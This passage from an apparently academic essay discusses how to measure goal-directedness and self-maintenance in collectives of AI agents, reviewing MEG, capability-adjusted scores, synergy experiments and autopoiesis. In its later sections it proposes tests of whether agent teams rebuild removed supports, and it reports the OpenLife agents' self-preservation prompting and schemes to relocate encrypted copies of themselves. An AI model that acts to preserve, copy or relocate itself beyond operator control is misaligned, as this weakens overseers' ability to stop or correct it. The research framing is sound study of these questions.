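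The simulated citizens have a number for how much they like pollution, which a researcher can lower by exactly 0.1. Language models have no equivalent setting, and a sentence in a prompt may shift a preference by an unknown amount and change other behaviour too, so the test for a ruler would give less clear results. The framework also describes mechanisms that have settled, whereas a team's notes keep growing. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't capture the learning process or strategies that cycle.

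They also leave open how close an approximate fit must be. A model can easily beat the prediction that nothing will change, so a fairer comparison for the purchasing team would be a model without any goal, such as "the workers take the first name on the list". If that model predicts the effects of new prices and reversed lists equally well, the results give no reason to prefer the single-agent model. A numerical score for the team's goal-directedness is a separate measure, and it can be high whether or not a ruler supplies the goal.

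An easy first experiment would use the two workers who save 1 together at A and 2 together at E. The company tells both workers about the savings, starts them at A and lets them choose separately over many rounds. If they stay at A, a model of two agents predicts their choices better than a model of one, even though they share a goal. If they move to E, the company can change the savings so that C becomes the best choice and see whether they move together again.

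## Behavioural measures of goal-directedness

A measure of goal-directedness gives a system a higher score the better a given goal predicts what the system does. The company can use one to check how well a single-agent model predicts the purchasing team's orders. Most such measures need only the system's behaviour and some knowledge of what its actions lead to, and the company can get both from its order log and delivery slips. Researchers developed most of these measures for single agents. For a collective, a high score doesn't show which part the goal belongs to.

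### A score for how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a formula, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Like Kenton and colleagues, they use the example of a mouse between two squares, but theirs sees which one holds the cheese. Suppose it goes to the cheese 80% of the time. To score the mouse, one has to know how a mouse that wants cheese would behave, and that depends on how competent it is. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every success rate the mouse could have and, for each, take the most random behaviour that achieves it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its success rate. For a single decision, the resulting policies have the form

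*p*(*d*) = exp(*βu*(*d*)) / Σ exp(*βu*(*d*′))

where *u*(*d*) is the expected utility of option *d*, the sum runs over all the options, and *β* sets how strongly the policy favours better ones. At *β* = 0, every option is equally likely. MEG is the advantage of the best-predicting policy over random guessing:

MEG = max E[Σ (log *p*(*D*) − log(1/*n*))]

The maximum is over the policies *p*, E is the average over what the system actually does, and the sum runs over its decisions *D*, each with *n* options. For the mouse, the best-predicting policy also goes to the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss gets log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69.

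A system that chooses uniformly at random scores zero. So does any system whose decisions can't affect the utility in question, so the purchasing team scores zero on a utility that depends only on whether it rains. A system that always takes the single best of *n* options gets the maximum score, log *n* per decision.

Suppose the purchasing team sends 90% of its orders to A and 2.5% to each of the other four suppliers, and the company wants a score for the goal of buying from A. The best-predicting policy has the same percentages, so the score per order is

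0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.025 + log 5 ≈ 1.15 nats

out of a maximum of log 5 ≈ 1.61. Scores add up over decisions, so 50 orders would give about 57 nats out of 80. The company should therefore compare averages per order, or the busier team will look more goal-directed.

The formula also gives consistent failure a positive score. A team that never bought from A and divided its orders evenly among the others would score log 5 − log 4 ≈ 0.22 for the goal of buying from A. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

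If the company doesn't know the team's goal, it can take the highest score over a class of utility functions, such as all those that depend only on which supplier delivers. Suppose the remaining 10% of orders all go to E. The score for wanting A is still 1.15, because under that goal the other suppliers are all equally good. A utility function that ranks A first, E second and the rest far behind can score up to 1.28, so it describes the team's behaviour better than wanting A alone.

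The class of functions needs limits, though, because otherwise a system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in scoring a language model against the text it produces. The company should score the team on consequences, such as who delivers and at what price.

### The same score from different parts

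Imagine three versions of the team that all send 90% of their orders to A. In one, a line of routing code assigns the orders. In another, the router lists the suppliers alphabetically and the workers nearly always take the first name. In the third, the workers read every offer, exchange arguments and usually decide on A. All three score 1.15, because the formula contains only the orders and their consequences. To tell the versions apart, the company has to intervene, for example by making the router assign or list suppliers at random:

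| How orders come to go to A | Score for A before | Score for A after |
|---|---|---|
| Routing code assigns them | 1.15 | 0 |
| Workers take the first name | 1.15 | 0 |
| Workers deliberate and choose A | 1.15 | 1.15 |

A further score separates the first two. After the change, workers who take the first name still score 1.15 for wanting whatever stands first.

MEG can treat any set of variables as the decisions, so the company could score one worker instead of the whole team. If the router's code names A in 90% of its instructions and the worker always obeys, the worker scores 1.15 for the goal of choosing A, but the full 1.61 for the goal of choosing whichever supplier the instruction names. The gap comes from the 10% of instructions that name another supplier. MacDermott and colleagues note that MEG will not detect this obedience unless the goals being tested can depend on the instruction.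 Even then, the log is only weak evidence that the worker is following the router, since the same supplier file might guide both.

When the suspected goal is a single favourite option, A, MEG adds no information because A's share of orders completely determines it. MEG becomes useful when the best choice keeps changing, as it does for a team that seeks the lowest total cost while prices and delivery fees change. It also puts different goals on one scale.

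### Performance compared with ability

A team may pursue a goal wholeheartedly and still do badly, for instance because its workers misread price lists. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate effort from ability. They compare what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by fully using the abilities it has shown elsewhere:

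goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (achievable − random)

All three quantities are average results on the task. A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than random choice. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated its abilities.

The tasks involve three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model can measure a block as often as it likes, but every measurement has a random error of about 10%. In the information-gathering task, it has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. To find out what was achievable, Everitt and colleagues first had the model estimate one block's height as a separate task and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 choices with errors of that size. If towers of two random blocks average 15 cm, the simulated choices average 17.5 cm, and the model's own towers average 16.5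 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15)/(17.5 − 15) = 0.6.

The other three tasks were to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal in height as possible, to do the same while carrying out every move despite random slips and distracting text, and to do all this without being told the heights. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, the newest being Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall somewhat short when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when finding the height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so.

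The score also differed from performance. No model did the building task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on it because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a tower it had been told to build, but no better than the others when it also had to plan, so its score was lower. The ranking of models stayed roughly the same across the four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it stayed well below what it could have achieved.

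Everitt and colleagues tested only single models without an orchestration layer. To apply their method to the purchasing team, the company would first test each member alone on its own job, such as comparing offers or splitting an order into lots. It would then simulate a team whose members make errors as large as those measured in these tests, and compare the simulated costs with the real ones. If random choice costs 10% more than the cheapest offers, the simulated team 2% more and the real team 4% more, the team's goal-directedness score for the lowest price is (10 − 4)/(10 − 2) = 0.75.

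In a team, however, the missing quarter has more possible causes. A worker may be less careful when its job is part of a larger one, or the router may lose messages even when every member is using its full ability. Everitt and colleagues assume that a model understands how to combine the subtasks, and they checked this in the logs. In a collective, the orchestration layer largely handles that step. A badly coordinated team can score 1 if the company counts coordination as one of the team's abilities, but the same team looks unmotivated if it doesn't. Both choices are defensible, so the company should calculate both scores and compare them.

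The orchestration layer might also raise the score. If models work harder on a job when it is their only one, a planner that gives each worker one small job could make the team more goal-directed than any member would be with the whole task, without anyone giving the workers a stronger goal. This is a conjecture, but the company could easily test it by giving one worker a whole order.

A low score can also point to a competing goal. Everitt and colleagues measured only the pursuit of goals stated in the prompt, and they mention that models may have trained goals, such as keeping answers short, that conflict with these. Suppose A raises its price by 4% and the team keeps buying from it. The score for finding the lowest price falls, while the score for buying from A stays at (0.9 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.875. The company would see that the team is giving up one goal for another, but not which part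 of the team is responsible.

### Ten agents guess a number

Either of the scores above could describe a group whose members ignore one another. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looks for signs that members of a group work as a unit. Ten agents each name a number from 0 to 50, and the sum has to match a hidden target. The agents don't know the size of the group or what the others guess. After each round, they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. If they all respond in the same way, the sum swings back and forth past the target, so some have to change their guesses more than others.

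Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The first explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second added a persona for each agent, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third kept the personas and also told agents to consider what the others might guess and adjust their own guesses to complement the group.

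The measure comes from information theory. Two agents' current guesses carry some information about what happens next, and one can divide it into four parts:

*I*(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) = unique₁ + unique₂ + redundant + synergistic

Unique information is available from only one agent. Redundant information is available from either, which is different from each being able to sustain a goal. Synergistic information is available only from both together. Suppose two workers each toss a coin to choose between A and E, and the router sends the next order to A if they chose alike and to E if they didn't. One worker's choice doesn't help predict where the next order goes, but the two choices together determine it, so the pair has one bit of synergy.

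Riedl calculated the synergy between pairs of agents in predicting their own next guesses. He also scored the whole group by taking the information that the group's current error carries about its next error and subtracting the information that each agent's guess carries about that next error. He then measured how much three agents' guesses jointly reveal about the group's next error.

| | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
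|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| *p*-value for the whole-group score being above zero | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| *p*-value for the joint information of three agents being above zero | 0.97 | 0.85 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Groups under every prompt showed some synergy, but only in those told to think about others did the agents' guesses reliably indicate where the group was heading. Riedl interprets this as a change from a collection of individuals into a stable unit. In these groups, the guesses of three agents gave hardly more information about the group's direction than those of the best pair among them, so the stability came from agents aligning with one another rather than any more complex structure. The prompts did not significantly affect how often groups found the number. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success,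 but groups with more of both did better (*p* = 0.014).

The evidence for synergy is weaker than the smallest *p*-values suggest. Only about 3.5% of groups individually had a significant whole-group score, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, so the evidence comes from combining all the groups. The results also depend on how the guesses are processed. When Riedl sorted them into three levels instead of two and removed simple time trends, pairs showed synergy under the plain and persona prompts but not under the one about others. In what he considers the stricter test, he instead removed the behaviour of an agent that mechanically guesses the midpoint, and found synergy only under the prompt about others. The task is a single game and GPT-4.1 is now an old model, although Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 gave broadly similar results.

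### What the prompt changed

The experiment is an intervention on the orchestration layer because it varied the prompts and kept the game and the model fixed. It shows that the prompts help to control how the group coordinates. However, groups using the small model Llama 3.1 8B largely failed to stop swinging past the target, so the coordination apparently needs both a suitable prompt and a model that can follow it.

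Every prompt in Riedl's experiment gave the agents the same goal, which was to help their group reach the mystery number. The way the agents combined their efforts changed between prompts, and the prompt that produced the most stable groups had explicitly asked for complementary guesses. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what controls coordination than about whose goal it is. Testing the latter would require removing the goal from some agents' prompts, or giving those agents a different one, and seeing whether the group still approached the number.

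Synergy can also exist without a goal. The two workers who toss coins have as much synergy as a pair can have about a single yes-or-no outcome, and they aren't trying to achieve anything. Riedl warns against inferring sophisticated thought from synergy, which also appears in simple contagion processes.

A goal can also exist without synergy. Suppose that in every run, all three workers in a purchasing team always buy from the same supplier, which is A in half of the runs and E in the other half. Across the runs, the team's current supplier gives one bit of information about its next one, but so does each worker's. The whole-group score is therefore 1 − 3 = −2 bits, even though the workers always agree. Redundant information lowers this score, as Riedl acknowledges, so the score will miss a preference that every member shares.

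Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that a group's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes. This is a reasonable condition for saying that a whole does more than its parts, but it presupposes a task. As they acknowledge, their theory doesn't determine what counts as a part, which outcome to predict or how far ahead to look. In the guessing game, Riedl chose the group's error as the outcome because he already knew what the agents were trying to do. If a team's goal were unknown, a researcher would first have to guess it, perhaps using MEG, and could then ask whether the members pursue it jointly.

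### Whether the score depends on the observer

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and MEG is one of their main targets. They start with goals that are out of reach. If there is no cheese, a mouse that wants some has no best direction to go in, so it may as well wander at random. MEG gives such a mouse a score of zero. They reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every mouse is equally directed towards the missing cheese.

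This objection seems weak, because MacDermott and colleagues present MEG as a measure of evidence and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. If supplier A closes down, we can no longer tell from the team's orders whether it wants A, so a score of zero is correct. Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it moves, and suspect that the verdict depends on how the model is set up. But if every move has the same utility, the most random policy chooses evenly among the moves and predicts no better than chance, so the score is again zero. Everitt and colleagues' formula is undefined in such cases, since it divides zero by zero. The company can avoid the problem by testing the team only where it could succeed.

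A more serious problem is that the same behaviour can fit both narrow and broad goals. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The purchasing team might want supplier A, any supplier it has used before, or punctual delivery. MEG tends to favour the narrower description, because letting a utility function depend on more details never lowers the best score, since the function can ignore them. MacDermott and colleagues saw this in an experiment where a simulated agent had to cross a windy grid without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the best policy's score for the true goal fell, because reaching a larger area is weaker evidence of trying. Its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because it always went to the nearest goal squares, as if it wanted only those.

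They also prove that MEG can't distinguish some means from ends. If the team's orders affect punctuality only through the choice of supplier, the team scores at least as high for wanting particular suppliers as for wanting punctuality. We would therefore expect a high score for A even if the team cared only about delivery times. Making all the suppliers equally punctual, as in Kenton and colleagues' approach, would distinguish the two goals.

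Someone who follows Dennett can accept all this. On that view, the right goal to attribute is the one that best predicts the system's behaviour across the situations of interest, including untried ones. If "wants A" and "wants a familiar supplier" make different predictions, the company can test a case where they differ, such as a familiar supplier under new ownership. If two descriptions agree in every possible case, there is nothing further to find out. This seems a good answer for anyone who can run experiments, but it is a poor one for someone who has only last year's log. MacDermott and colleagues concede that their score may not hold if circumstances change.

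The most important objection for a collective is that its agents influence each other. Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the grid, each watching what the other does. Each mouse's decision depends on the other's, so the causal diagram contains a loop, which MEG's definition doesn't allow. Methods from game theory can handle some loops, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

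The company can often avoid the loop. In the purchasing team, one worker writes a note, another reads it and places an order, and the first reads the result. Treating these as separate events in time removes the loop from the diagram. The company can also treat all the members' decisions as one set and score the team as a whole, which MEG's definition permits. With either approach, the calculation remains hard for a large team with a long history, and MacDermott and colleagues have tried the calculation only in a small grid.

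Part of the objection remains, because a worker's colleagues are part of its surroundings and their behaviour affects its score. A worker may buy from A only because the planner checks other orders more closely, and would score nothing for A under a different planner. To find out who holds the goal, the company has to measure each worker among different colleagues, since adding up the members' separate scores won't work. This amounts to a swap test with MEG as the outcome.

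Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well an observer's model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They think this follows from Dennett's own view, since several interpretations of one system can be equally valid if each predicts well. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies in one sentence that measuring makes the interpretation explicit and relates it to stated candidate goals. That is probably enough for the paper's own argument, which concerns agents with any of a wide range of goals, but in the case of the purchasing team, the dispute is about which goal to attribute.

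The better reply is that observers choose what to measure but not what the result will be. Two engineers who agree on the decisions, the possible goals and the conditions will get the same score of 1.15, and both will see it fall to zero when the router shuffles the list. A score that depends on the choice of variables can therefore still be right or wrong, but it can't be used to decide which variables to include, such as whether to count the router as part of the team. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools if people state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. In practice, this position differs little from the limitations that MacDermott and colleagues list themselves. *Math for AI safety* (2026) considers the intentional stance increasingly useful for AI agents but still asks mathematicians for definitions of goals and beliefs that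 are precise enough for measurement.

### Adding evidence from inside

A newer approach examines a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids towards a goal square. Rotating or mirroring a grid did not significantly change its performance, which suggests it was responding to the goal rather than to a particular layout. It also fetched a key when it needed one to open a door.

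But when Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When it had two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. An observer who measured its moves only against the goal square would record a slight loss of accuracy and miss the model's tendency to go for keys. The purchasing team, too, may have tendencies that appear only when the list includes a particular distracting item.

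Arghal and colleagues also trained separate programs, called probes, to read the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the model's position and the goal's, along with some of the model's planned moves, and most of its actions fitted this map. This helps distinguish a model that is lost from one that isn't trying, which is hard to do from behaviour alone. However, a probe can find information that the model doesn't act on.

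Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals can be read from a model's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. A program given only the networks' weights, the fixed numbers that training produces, could not identify which task each had learned. Arghal and colleagues read a model's activity during a particular decision instead, so the two results are compatible. The failure suggests that a probe trained on one model may be useless on another, which is a problem for a team whose members run on different models.

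In a collective, a probe could provide evidence that behaviour lacks about where a goal is located. If the planner's internal activity already favours A before the router has sent any list, the list can't be the only source of the preference. But some of the collective's knowledge and intentions are stored in its notes, outside any model, where a probe can't detect them. Rajcic and Søgaard make a similar point about single agents, whose goals may depend partly on their surroundings.

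A team's shared notes also affect how long it keeps a goal. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades how stably a system holds a goal when its instructions are ambiguous or somebody tries to redirect it. At the lowest level, a system only reacts. Higher up, it can restate a goal but is easily diverted, and above that it can keep a goal within a single context. With shared notes, a team could keep a goal beyond a single context even if none of its workers can.

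Jørgensen and colleagues suggest combining scores for single agents with their own test of whether a group acts as one. If the purchasing team passed that test, the company could score the whole team for several candidate goals, then replace one part at a time and recalculate the scores. Suppose the score for A drops to zero with a new router while the score for the lowest price stays the same. The team then needed the original router to prefer A, but can pursue the lowest price without it.

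## Whether the collective maintains itself

Swap tests and goal-directedness scores don't measure who or what keeps the purchasing team running. One tradition in the philosophy of biology holds that only a system that keeps itself in existence has goals of its own. On this view, if the company restarts the team, pays for it and repairs it, the team could buy from supplier A for years without having a goal of its own.

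### Lasting, repairing and producing

A system lasts if it still exists later, even if it does nothing, like a stone. It repairs damage if it restores a broken or missing part, as skin closes over a cut. It produces the conditions of its own existence if its activity maintains what that activity needs, whether or not anything has gone wrong. For example, a candle flame melts wax and turns it into the vapour it burns.

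A system can last, repair itself or produce the conditions it needs without doing all three. A flame produces the conditions it needs to keep burning but can't relight itself once blown out. An old car can last a century because mechanics repair it. A purchasing team might restore a deleted file and still depend on the company for its computers, money and schedule. Self-maintenance covers both repair and production, provided the system does the work itself. A year of orders in the log shows only that the team has lasted.

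### From self-production to goals

In *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, the biologists Maturana and Varela use "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-production, to name what they think distinguishes living things. An autopoietic system exists only as long as its own processes keep producing it. Their main example is the cell. DNA helps specify proteins, some of those proteins drive the reactions that make more DNA, proteins and fats, and the fats and proteins form the membrane that holds the reactions together.

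Maturana and Varela call living systems "purposeless systems", so autopoiesis is not a theory of natural purpose. In their view, a purpose belongs to an observer's description, and an observer can describe any predictable machine as having one. Rajcic and Søgaard take a similar position on goal-directedness. Maturana and Varela do derive individuality from autopoiesis. All changes in a living system are subordinate to maintaining its organisation, and this determines what belongs to the system and what doesn't.

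Their successors added the claim about goals, mainly through the idea of organisational closure, which Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio develop in the book *Biological Autonomy* (2015). They define a constraint as something that channels a process without being used up by it, as a blood vessel directs blood. Vessels and hearts wear out, so something has to renew them. In an animal, the heart pumps the blood that feeds the vessels' cells, and the vessels carry oxygen to the heart. A system has organisational closure when its constraints maintain one another in this way. In *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems* (2013), Mossio, Bich and Moreno argue that one can't adequately explain living things without it.

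The argument about goals can be put in four steps:

1. A goal is a system's own only if success and failure matter to that system, and not just to whoever uses or watches it.
2. They can matter to the system only if its existence depends on what it does.
3. The right kind of dependence requires closure, so that the system's parts maintain one another.
4. So only systems with organisational closure have goals of their own.

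Mossio and Bich (2014) argue in *What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?* that an organism's organisation is purposive because the organism determines itself, in the sense that the effects of its activity help to determine the conditions under which it exists.

Without the third premise, many useful objects would qualify. A cook keeps a knife that cuts well and throws out one that doesn't, so the knife's existence depends on what it does, but the cook does all the maintaining. The same is true of a purchasing team that a company renews every year because the team saves money. The second premise is more open to challenge, since it assumes that things can matter to a system only through its own survival.

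*A Matter of Time* (2026) states a strict version of closure, which comes from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. Every part that brings something about within the system must be produced and maintained by other processes in the same system. Ordinary feedback doesn't meet this requirement. For example, a thermostat and a heater affect each other, but neither makes or repairs the other. The paper adds that in conventional machines today, both goals and the repair of essential parts still come mostly from outside.

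AI agents might be an exception. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) proposes that designers can configure an agent to be autopoietic, so that it keeps rebuilding itself from within. The four steps don't exclude this, because a cell assembled in a laboratory would still be a cell. But a design that calls for self-maintenance may not achieve it, and the structure around a collective can make it hard to tell whether the design has worked.

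### Reeds in a pond

Biologists face a similar difficulty in explaining how single cells came to form larger organisms. Natural selection can act on groups only if groups differ, reproduce and resemble their parents, and the earliest groups of cells had no means of reproducing as groups. One proposed answer is an ecological scaffold, which *Individuality Through Ecology* (Bourrat, 2024) defines as an environmental structure through which individuals at one level acquire these three properties at a higher level.

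In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) explains the idea with a pond. Cells need oxygen, which is plentiful only at the surface, and they can stay there only by clinging to reeds. One cell settles on each reed and its descendants form a mat, separated from other mats by the gaps between the reeds. When a mat grows too heavy and sinks, cells from another mat colonise the empty reed, and the new mat resembles the one its founder came from. Mats therefore vary, reproduce and inherit, although the cells have no ability to make a mat reproduce. Reproduction depends on the reeds and the movement of cells between them, and without the reeds there would be no separate mats to select.

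Rainey also reports an experiment in which the scientists were the scaffold. They filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria, so that each community looked yellow. Every 48 hours they picked 30 communities and used two samples of about 100 cells from each to start 60 new ones. When they picked at random, every community was green after 35 rounds, because green cells grow faster. When they picked the yellowest, the communities stayed yellow. Yellowness was a stable property of the whole community, but the experimenters kept it stable by choosing which communities to continue.

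A company could do the same to purchasing teams without intending to. Suppose it runs 60 teams, closes the 30 with the most late deliveries each month, and copies the notes of the other 30 into new teams. If A is punctual, a preference for A will spread and persist. The company's monthly selection maintains the preference, even if no team does anything to preserve it.

A scaffolded group can later take over the work of its scaffold, a process biologists call endogenisation. In Rainey's bacterial communities, a mutant red cell whose interactions with green cells kept the colours balanced would leave more yellow offspring communities. Such mutants should spread until the communities stay yellow with less help from the scaffold. *Individuality Through Ecology* notes that one living partner can also serve as a scaffold for another. Rainey speculates that people and the AI devices they carry could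 come to depend on each other in this way if parents passed the devices' software on to their children.

Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues (2024), in *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, worked out in a model what happens when the scaffold goes. Cells live in patches that each hold *R* units of food. Whenever a cell eats, it either divides or leaves for an empty patch. A heritable trait, *θ*, sets the probability that it divides:

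- *θ* if it is alone in the patch
- 1 − *θ* if it has company

Cells ignore one another at *θ* = 0.5 and coordinate perfectly at *θ* = 1, where lone cells always divide and the others always leave. In large patches (*R* = 100), evolution can settle at either about 0.41 or 1, with a valley of low reproductive success between them at about 0.66. In small patches (*R* = 20), only 1 is stable. Doulcier and colleagues let a population settle at 0.41 in large patches, moved it to small ones for a while, and then moved it back. It returned to 0.41 after a short stay but remained at 1 after a long one, although it could not have reached 1 from 0.41 in large patches. After stays of intermediate length, either could happen. In a simpler version, where cells never respond to their neighbours, the trait always changed back with the environment.

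This persistence of a state after its cause has gone is called hysteresis. The cells that stay at 1 no longer need the small patches and do not rebuild them. So a collective that keeps a behaviour after losing a support hasn't necessarily repaired anything. Selection also requires many groups, some of which leave more descendants than others. A single purchasing team can't evolve this way, though its members might learn to do without a support.

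### Taking a support away

The company can test whether its team maintains itself by copying the team, as in a swap test, and removing one support from some of the copies. The support might be the scheduler that wakes the members, the script that restarts failed ones, the shared notes or the budget. The team may then stop working, carry on without the support, or rebuild it or make a substitute. Only the last outcome is direct evidence of self-maintenance. If the team carries on, either it never needed the support or it has learned to manage without it. The company can find out which by removing the same support from a newly built team. If the new team stops and the old one carries on, the old team must have acquired something while the support was in place.

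The test is informative only if the members have some means of rebuilding. A team without permission to write files can't restore its notes, however well organised it is. The company should also make the withdrawal look like a fault. If the company announced that it had switched off the scheduler, rebuilding the scheduler would be disobedience, which the test isn't meant to measure. The company should run the copies on isolated machines, because a team looking for a new scheduler might find one on somebody else's computer.

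The logs will show which part did the rebuilding, but not what that part depends on. Suppose the workers rewrite lost notes, the planner replaces failed workers, a restart script revives the planner, and an engineer reinstalls the script when it breaks. The team then depends on someone outside it to repair the script. If the notes held a copy of the script and a worker could reinstall it, another part of the team could restore each part.

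Even this team would rely on electricity and on the supplier that runs its models. Needing electricity doesn't rule out self-maintenance, because cells need food. Relying on the supplier's models is a stronger objection, since they do most of the team's work and the team can neither make nor repair them. The models seem more like an organ than like food, so the closure would be partial at best.

### Who restarts the workers

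The simplest form of repair belongs to the platform on which the team runs. Every few seconds, a program checks whether each worker is responding and starts a fresh copy of any that isn't. From outside, this looks like a team that heals. But the planner may also have a tool for starting workers, and in normal use it would never get the chance to use it, because the platform is faster. The company can separate the two by stopping a worker and switching off one possible repairer at a time, with 20 runs each:

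| What the company switches off besides one worker | Runs with a replacement within an hour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 |
| The platform's restart program | 17 |
| The planner's tool for starting workers | 20 |
| Both | 0 |

In ordinary operation, the platform makes all the repairs. The planner could make most of them, but someone who only watched the team would not discover this. A 0 in the second row would have meant that only the platform could make repairs.

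If the restart program belongs to the orchestration layer, and that layer is part of the collective, then the team contains a part that repairs other parts. But something still has to restart the restart program, and if an engineer does it, the wider team isn't closed either.

### Rewriting notes and recruiting members

Lost notes can come back without anyone trying to recover them, as they did in the earlier swap test, because the workers add a line after every order anyway. The writing counts as repair only if it responds to the loss. To check this, the company can compare how the workers behave before and after it empties the file. If they go on adding one line per order, the notes are coming back as a by-product of routine work. If they stop buying, go through old delivery slips and reconstruct the list of open orders, they are repairing the notes.

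Whether the notes help keep the team in existence also depends on what they contain. A list of passwords or instructions for starting the planner might help, but a remark about A's punctuality does not. A team can therefore preserve its preference for A without maintaining itself, or the reverse.

Recruitment looks like stronger evidence that a collective maintains itself, because new members do the work. In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent creates subagents because its prompts tell it to, but the subagents do nothing to keep the lead agent running and don't replace it if it crashes. The recruitment also depends on a prompt that only the operator restores.

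Recruitment in the purchasing team would come closer to closure if the workers could also replace the planner. Suppose the planner stops responding, and one worker copies its instructions from the notes, starts a new planner and hands over the unfinished orders. The members are then maintaining one another. Using an existing model rather than building one doesn't count against them, just as a firm can maintain its workforce by hiring people from outside. However, the company should check the prompts for a sentence such as "if the planner fails, start another". With that sentence, the members still do the repair, but the operator maintains the rule for doing it. If the members also replace the planner in copies of the team whose prompts lack the sentence, the repair doesn't depend on that instruction.

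### Six agents on a budget

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) came close to a withdrawal test on the budget. The experiment released six agents onto the internet for about twelve weeks, using models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each agent wakes on a schedule and reads files it has written about who it is and how to act, because the model keeps no memory between sessions. It can rewrite these files and, later in the experiment, change the interval between wakings. Every call to the model costs money, and an agent that runs out of money stops.

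The agents started with a balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep going before it ran out. The researchers then paid a basic income of $15 a day. Around day 85, a stranger bought a book of one agent's essays for $5, the first income any agent had earned on its own. People also created the agents' accounts and repaired failures. So the researchers did most of the maintenance, and Masumori and colleagues do not claim that their system has closure or autopoiesis.

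It is less clear how much of the failure was due to the agents themselves. Websites kept them out with phone checks and puzzles meant to exclude machines, so even agents capable of maintaining themselves might have failed. Masumori and colleagues also blame the agents' design. They found that a model that solves assigned problems competently is much worse at finding the problems it would need to solve to survive. A fairer test would offer the agents paid work they could certainly do and check whether they took it as their balance fell.

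The agents did more to maintain their memories and their ties to one another. They designed a scheme in which established agents sign a digital fingerprint of another agent's memory to confirm that the agent is still the same individual. In another scheme, the group can agree that an agent's computer has failed, and an encrypted copy of the agent may then move elsewhere. Both schemes distinguish members from outsiders, so they resemble the internal mechanisms that *Scaffolding individuality* treats as the mark of a genuine evolutionary individual. Testing the second scheme would require stopping one agent's computer and seeing whether the others restore the agent.

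It is also uncertain how much of this came from the agents. The platform's original prompt called each agent a personal assistant and told it not to pursue self-preservation. The researchers replaced this with a description of the agents as artificial life living in the real world. Activity the agents initiated then rose steeply, but Masumori and colleagues concede that they can't separate its emergence from the effect of the new wording. A third group of agents, whose prompts neither forbade nor encouraged self-preservation, would have helped separate the two.

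It is also unclear which "self" is being maintained. The researchers organised each agent around its own persistence, but six agents could each persist while the group broke up, and a group could outlast all its original members by replacing them. To test a collective, the company has to withdraw something the group needs, such as the means of handing over work, and not just something each member needs.

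### A flame and a missile

Self-maintenance does not seem to be enough for having goals. A candle flame maintains itself by producing the heat that vaporises its fuel, but nobody thinks it has any. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, raises this objection with autocatalysis, in which the products of a reaction speed up the same reaction. He argues that autocatalysis has the defining features of autopoiesis without being purposive.

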